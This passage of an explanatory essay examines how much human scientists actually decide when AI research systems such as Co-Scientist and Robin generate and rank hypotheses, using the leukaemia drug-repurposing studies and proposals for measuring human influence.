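| A rewritten goal | Nearly all later prompts | The rest of the run |
| The Meta-review agent's summary | The other agents' prompts | The rest of the run |
| Notes at an Agent Laboratory checkpoint | One subtask and the work that builds on it | The rest of the project |
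| Laboratory data in Robin | The next set of proposals | Later rounds on the same disease |
| An edit to a prompt in Robin's code | Every task that uses the prompt | All later runs with that code |

Co-Scientist's memory stores the state of a run, but the published workflow doesn't carry a scientist's corrections into the next run. A scientist who explains that the laboratory can't work with live viruses may have to explain it again in a later run, so it makes sense to keep a list of such corrections and paste it into each new goal.

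Gottweis and colleagues suggest that future versions could learn from human and experimental feedback through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This would make corrections last, but it could also spread some users' preferences to everyone, as could a judge trained on scientists' ratings.

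## How much the human decides

Google's leukaemia study records fairly fully who made each decision between the research goal and the laboratory test. Gottweis and colleagues started with 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, ten of them rare, or 78,200 possible drug-disease pairs. Co-Scientist proposed new uses for the drugs and reviewed its own proposals. Oncologists received 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia and chose five to test on cells, and three of the five worked.

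### From 2,300 drugs to five

People did some of the narrowing before the software started. The team supplied a list of approved drugs, which ruled out every unapproved compound, however promising.

People also shaped the ranking. The team kept only the pairs that scored at least 4 on Co-Scientist's 1-to-5 review scale and at least 0.99 in the Cancer Dependency Map (DepMap), a public database of experiments in which researchers disable genes in cancer cells to see which ones the cells need. The DepMap score is the probability that a cell line needs a given gene to survive. For each pair, the team used the score of the gene that the drug is known to target.

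Gottweis and colleagues call this a "rapid sanity check", but it helped determine which candidates the oncologists saw. A drug that kills leukaemia cells through a side effect on another protein could easily fail it. The check also doesn't exclude genes that almost every cell needs, so a drug that harms healthy cells could pass. The team added this filter themselves, so another laboratory that typed the same goal into Co-Scientist wouldn't necessarily get the same 30 candidates.

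The oncologists then looked for drugs that act on several disease processes at once, such as inflammation, metabolism and cell growth. They chose binimetinib (used for melanoma), pacritinib (used for a bone-marrow disease), dimethyl fumarate (used for multiple sclerosis) and two cholesterol drugs, cerivastatin and pravastatin. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the survival of the leukaemia cells. Pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect, though the team shows their results for only one cell line.

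The software cut 2,300 drugs to 30, keeping about one in 77, and the oncologists cut those 30 to five, keeping one in six. By that count the oncologists did less of the narrowing, but the count exaggerates the software's influence because ruling out clearly unsuitable drugs, such as antacids, takes no expertise. The oncologists could choose from 142,506 possible sets of five, so they still had plenty of freedom. A panel that cared most about mild side effects might well have picked a different five. Measuring the panel's influence would require comparing its choices with the five top-ranked drugs.

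### The search that produced KIRA6

In the separate search for drugs with no earlier evidence, Co-Scientist received no DepMap scores and no expert feedback. Experts then "reviewed and selected the top three repurposing candidates", which were KIRA6, leflunomide and nanvuranlat. This could mean that they only approved the first three drugs on the software's list, or that they picked the three they liked best.

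KIRA6 was the only one of the three that Gottweis and colleagues count as effective. They measured its IC50, the concentration that produces half of the maximum effect, so a lower figure means a more potent drug:

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, non-cancerous control | 180 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |

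KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against KG-1a as against the control cells, which is why the team considers it promising. But it was less potent against two of the leukaemia lines than against the control. The results the team shows for leflunomide and nanvuranlat come from MOLM-13, the line most resistant to KIRA6. A laboratory testing all three drugs only on MOLM-13 would have had much less reason to favour KIRA6, and the other two might have done better on KG-1a.

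The choice of cells therefore affected which hypothesis counted as a success. Co-Scientist and a clinical expert both contributed to the reasoning behind that choice. A person can thus influence the result by deciding how to test a hypothesis as well as which one to test.

### Four hours of expert time

The published times for the leukaemia work come from a third search, for drug combinations. A clinician wrote the goal in under an hour, and the final review and selection took about three hours. Gottweis and colleagues report similar times for the liver fibrosis and antimicrobial-resistance work. The scientists involved said Co-Scientist had done work that would otherwise take days or weeks.

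The laboratory tested seven drug combinations on two leukaemia cell lines. Five were synergistic in MOLM-13 and three in KG-1a, meaning that the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict.

The experts spent most of their time, three hours, choosing among proposals, where a mistake would have wasted laboratory time. But the hour spent on the goal may have affected the outcome more, because that was when the clinician asked for combinations rather than single drugs. If the experts had 30 proposals to read, each would get six minutes, which is enough to spot a drug with a known problem but hardly enough to check the literature behind it.

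### Who chose in Robin and the AI Scientist

In Robin's first round on macular degeneration, the software ranked 30 candidates, and Ghareeb and colleagues tested the top five: exendin-4, fingolimod, MFGE8, Y-27632 and a combination of AICAR and TUDCA. The staff could have refused any of them, but the laboratory would have tested the same five if nobody had read the list. By the counterfactual test, the staff's role in this choice looks like approval, although people had to decide how many drugs to test and later replaced the material the cells were meant to engulf.

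In the second round, the laboratory tested ten of Robin's new proposals. Ghareeb and colleagues give no rule for choosing them, so that round may have involved more human judgement. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) names two candidates from the later work, ripasudil and a compound called KL001. A person also decides when to stop, since the cycle is meant to continue until a human has a satisfactory drug.

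People did much more selecting with the AI Scientist. Clune says the team picked the most promising outputs at every stage and ended with three papers to submit to the workshop. The team required each paper to fit the workshop's topic, have code that implemented the idea and ran without errors, and be formatted correctly. Nobody changed the text. One of the three passed, with reviewer scores of 6, 7 and 6.

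According to Clune, the system would have produced the same papers without the filtering, along with others and at a higher total cost. That is probably right about the content of each paper, but people chose which three manuscripts the workshop's reviewers saw, and different people might have chosen another three. How impressive one success out of three is also depends on whether the team chose from ten drafts or a hundred.

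Software could take over this selection too. The AI Scientist includes an automated reviewer that predicts whether a conference will accept a paper. On papers newer than its training data, its balanced accuracy, which weights accepted and rejected papers equally, was 66 percent. Human reviewers had the same figure in an earlier study of how often they agree with one another. But these were ordinary conference papers, and the automated reviewer may be less accurate on papers written by a similar model.

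### Who decides what

The table shows who made each decision in seven uses of these systems. A sub-goal is the narrower target the software works towards, such as a disease mechanism.

| System and use | Question | Sub-goal | Criteria | Ranking | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, first leukaemia search | Scientists | Software, within a list of approved drugs | Google's defaults and the scientists' preferences | Software's review scores and the scientists' DepMap filter | Oncologists, from 30 candidates |
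| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Scientists | Scientists chose the area of biology, software the targets | Google's defaults and the scientists' prompt | Software | Experts, from the top-ranked targets |
| Robin, macular degeneration | Scientists named the disease | Software | Developers, guided by experts' earlier choices | Software | Scientists, who took the top five in the first round |
| AI Scientist, without a template | Scientists gave a theme | Software | Software, then people | Software, with people filtering at each stage | Software chose experiments, people chose papers |
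| Kosmos | Scientists | Software | Software | Software, without a tournament | Software, within the dataset |
| AlphaEvolve | Scientists | Scientists, through the evaluator | Scientists, through the evaluator | The evaluator | Software, which runs every candidate |
| AutoDiscovery | Software | Software | Developers, through the measure of surprise | Software | Software, within the user's budget |

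People set the question in every system except AutoDiscovery, and software does most of the ranking in all of them. The systems differ most in how much of the sub-goal a person specifies. A mathematician who writes an evaluator for AlphaEvolve defines the target exactly, while someone who types "macular degeneration" into Robin leaves the software to choose the mechanism and the laboratory test.

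Developers also make a large share of the decisions, because their design limits what a system can propose. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a system that can vary only numerical parameters can discover only hypotheses that can be expressed as parameter settings. A user can't remove this kind of limit by rewriting the goal.

### The scientist sets the goal

The usual argument that scientists remain in control has three steps, each partly true: scientists set the goal, the software judges hypotheses against it, and scientists choose what to test. In Thakur's description, researchers "set the research objectives and decide which proposals warrant experimental testing".

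A goal can leave important choices open, such as which patients should receive a drug. A clinical trial had found that binimetinib did little for leukaemia patients who had already had many treatments and whose cancer had mutations in the RAS genes. Co-Scientist suggested giving the drug to newly diagnosed patients instead, without genetic testing. Gottweis and colleagues later asked for a more detailed analysis and supplied a framework of clinical variables, including patients' characteristics, genetic risk and safety data. Co-Scientist then proposed treating frail patients who had already had many treatments, on the grounds that the body breaks binimetinib down by a route that avoids dangerous interactions with common antifungal drugs.

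The drug was the same in both analyses, but the recommended patient groups were almost opposite, and the second group resembled the one in the disappointing trial. A request for a new use for binimetinib in leukaemia doesn't determine which answer is better, so a doctor planning a trial would still have to choose between them.

A defender of human control could reply that scientists can rewrite their goals, with the clinical framework as an example of how to do it. A scientist who sees that the first answer ignores drug interactions can ask about them. But this works only for gaps the scientist notices. Someone who received only the proposal for newly diagnosed patients might never think to ask about antifungal drugs.

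Scientists seem to keep more control over the specific research question than over the research direction. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

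Robin reverses these roles, with the user supplying the broad subject and the software picking the specific question. If the habits of ChatGPT users carry over, many scientists would want more say over the sub-goal than Robin's standard workflow gives them. But they might behave differently with a system built to propose hypotheses. All three authors also have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

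### The software judges hypotheses against the goal

Even when a goal is carefully written, hypotheses still have to be judged against it. In Co-Scientist and Robin, a language model usually does this, and such models have often agreed only weakly with scientists about which hypothesis is better.

The best reply is that experiments are expensive, so people examine a proposal closely before they pay to test it. An oncologist did this with Co-Scientist's drug proposals before nine specialists rated them, and rejected bone-strengthening drugs such as pamidronate. Cancer patients who took these drugs had done better in observational studies, and a model that reads the literature could easily take this as evidence that the drugs act against the tumour. The oncologist recognised that the benefit came mainly from fewer fractures and other bone problems.

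This recorded refusal is much better evidence of human influence than a signature on an order form. It changed which proposals the specialists rated, though it didn't determine what was tested in the laboratory. The DepMap filter in the leukaemia study similarly checked the model's scores against experimental data, so a team can guard against poor scoring without reading every proposal.

Both kinds of scrutiny catch bad hypotheses that the software ranked high, but they can't recover good ones that it ranked low. Robin's first round also shows that the cost of an experiment doesn't guarantee that people will scrutinize the hypotheses first. Testing five drugs on cells in a dish is fairly cheap, and the staff may reasonably have decided that running the tests was quicker than arguing about the list. They would presumably look much harder at a proposal for a trial in patients.

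### The scientist chooses from a shortlist

Choosing five drugs from 30 is a real choice, but somebody or something else chose the 30. Heads of laboratories also choose from a shortlist, because they see the projects their students and postdocs bring them but not the ideas those people dropped. Nobody concludes that they have lost control of their laboratories. If they can delegate to people and keep control, a shortlist from software can't be enough to remove it.

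The comparison is fair but limited, because the head of a laboratory knows which postdoc is too cautious and which one oversells, and can ask either of them what they left out. Different laboratories also have different postdocs, whereas thousands of laboratories may use the same model, with the same blind spots.

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that such systems can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. On this view, the scientists who use them have to oversee them carefully, disclose what the systems contributed, and answer for the research. A postdoc who carelessly discards a good idea can be asked to explain, but if the software discards one, the scientist has to answer for an omission they may not know about.

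To show scientists what the ranking leaves out, the software could add five randomly chosen low-ranked hypotheses to a list of 25 top-ranked ones and hide the ranks. If a scientist picks the low-ranked ones about as often as the others, the ranking doesn't match that scientist's judgement, and it would be worth reading further down the list. This would take perhaps half an hour, since nobody has to test the hypotheses.

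### What "in the loop" promises

The developers of Co-Scientist and Robin both say that a scientist would always be in the loop. *Nature* published their papers with an editorial that Nature Asia lists under the title *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*.

A system can need humans without letting them decide. The opinion article *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* makes a similar distinction, treating the problem as how people can stay meaningfully engaged with systems that are hard to understand, not simply whether they remain present.

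The developers' plans could leave scientists with less control than they have now. Gottweis and colleagues write that connecting Co-Scientist to automated laboratories could eventually create a "closed-loop, autonomous system" that generates hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results. Ghareeb and colleagues want later versions of Robin to write laboratory protocols that need minimal human translation. A scientist could still set the goal for such a system, but would no longer have to make the final choice of experiments, which is now the clearest point of human control.

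Some companies already describe their systems as discoverers. An article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, reports that Anthropic announced a discovery in molecular biology on 23 September 2026 and credited it to a system of 950 Claude agents. Critics cited in the article object that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. But the credit a company assigns doesn't show who made the decisions. A company can credit its agents even when people chose every experiment, or its scientists when they only approved a list.

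### Changing the human's input

An experiment could show how much the human decides. Researchers would run a system with one human input, run it again with another, and compare which hypotheses the laboratory tested. Gottweis and colleagues and Ghareeb and colleagues don't report a comparison like this for their laboratory work. Several other comparisons come close:

| Comparison | What changed | What researchers measured | What is missing |
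|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist with experts' "best guess" answers | Whether an expert's idea was the starting point | Elo ratings | Any laboratory test |
| Agent Laboratory with and without human feedback | Whether a person reviewed each subtask | Reviewers' scores for the papers | Repeated attempts without advice |
| AlphaEvolve with and without a hint | One piece of advice in the prompt | The size of the mathematical set it found | Repeated runs of each version |
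| Liver fibrosis targets | Whether Co-Scientist or Peltz chose the target | Scarring in liver tissue | A second version of the human input |

The AlphaEvolve comparison is closest to the counterfactual test because the evaluator checks every candidate, so changing the prompt directly changes what the computer tests. The liver study measured the software's influence more than the scientist's. The laboratory tested three targets that Peltz hadn't proposed, but the study doesn't show how those targets would have changed if Peltz had written a different prompt.

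*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) describes a study in which people and language models wrote theories about racial and gender inequality, then revised them after seeing evidence from machine learning. It calls for randomised trials that assign different stages of research to AI or to human researchers and track productivity, quality and the diversity of ideas. Such a trial could show whether it matters more for a person to write the goal or to make the final choice.

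A smaller version would need no laboratory. A researcher could enter two wordings of a goal several times each and compare the shortlists. The overlap between lists *A* and *B* is the number of hypotheses on both, divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose each list has 30 drugs. Two runs with the same wording share 20 of them on average, which gives an overlap of 20/40, or 0.5. Two runs with different wordings share 12, which gives 12/48, or 0.25. The difference of 0.25 would be the effect of the wording, because comparing runs with the same wording already accounts for the software's randomness.

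The final choice needs a separate check, because experts can undo the effect of the goal's wording. If the same panel picks the same five drugs from each list, the change of wording made no difference to what the laboratory would test. The panel would have to judge the lists without knowing which goal produced each, ideally some weeks apart.

Better records would make past decisions easier to study. Zitnik imagines research in which scientists choose the experiments and AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. If that record also included which hypotheses scientists rejected, and why, anyone could see where a person had overruled the ranking.

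### When ideas outpace tests

The final choice becomes more important as software produces more hypotheses, but it also becomes harder to make carefully. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

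Laboratory work is the likely bottleneck, because steps such as growing a cell culture take just as long even when AI speeds up hypothesis generation. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports from the same survey that AI helps scientists less in the laboratory.

Suppose a laboratory can test five hypotheses a month and a scientist has three hours to choose them. The scientist can spend six minutes on each proposal if there are 30, but only 36 seconds if there are 300. Faced with 300, the scientist will probably read the top 30 and ignore the rest, so the software's ranking will have eliminated nine tenths of the proposals before anyone looks at them.

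Scientists could use the time they save to prevent this. Seven hours is enough to read 70 proposals at six minutes each. Codreanu and colleagues found substantial demand for help with checking AI's output, which suggests that many scientists already struggle to keep up, though their survey covers AI tools in general. A longer backlog also doesn't have to mean less control, because it might contain mostly weak ideas that can safely be left there, or good ones that a scientist has deliberately saved for later.

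Generating many ideas also moves some of the selection to a stage that scientists don't see. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that before any candidate reaches a laboratory, a system has to choose how to allocate its computation and when to stop. The allocation should depend on how plausible an idea is, how many resources it would take to examine, and how much a result would reduce uncertainty.

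Co-Scientist's Supervisor agent tracks whether new ideas or rewritten ones are doing better and assigns more computation to whichever is ahead. If rewriting looks more productive early in a run, the software may spend hours improving a few familiar proposals instead of looking for others. The scientist sees the improved proposals but can't tell which searches the software didn't make.

### Tasks that software completes alone

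In AI research, the experiments are programs, so software can do much more of the work. OpenAI has announced that it met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company's researchers also use coding agents to write code, run experiments and handle more complex tasks.

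That milestone is more about who does the work than who directs it. Software could complete every task without help while people still choose the questions and define each task.

But a task of several days involves many small decisions, such as which baseline to compare with, whether to repeat a strange result, and when to give up on an approach. Scientists who do the work themselves make these decisions and may change the question along the way, but if they delegate it, they can step in only by checking. In the ChatGPT study by Liao and colleagues, scientists followed up on the model's output after only about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request needed more expertise, so they at least directed their attention to where it was most useful.

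The work and expense of setting up an experiment give people fewer chances to intervene in AI research than in biology. A biologist has to order the drug, book the equipment and find someone to run the assay, and each step gives a person a reason to ask whether the experiment is worth doing. An agent with a computing budget can start the next experiment as soon as the last one ends. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and whether people still choose its experiments will depend on whether the company requires it to stop and ask.
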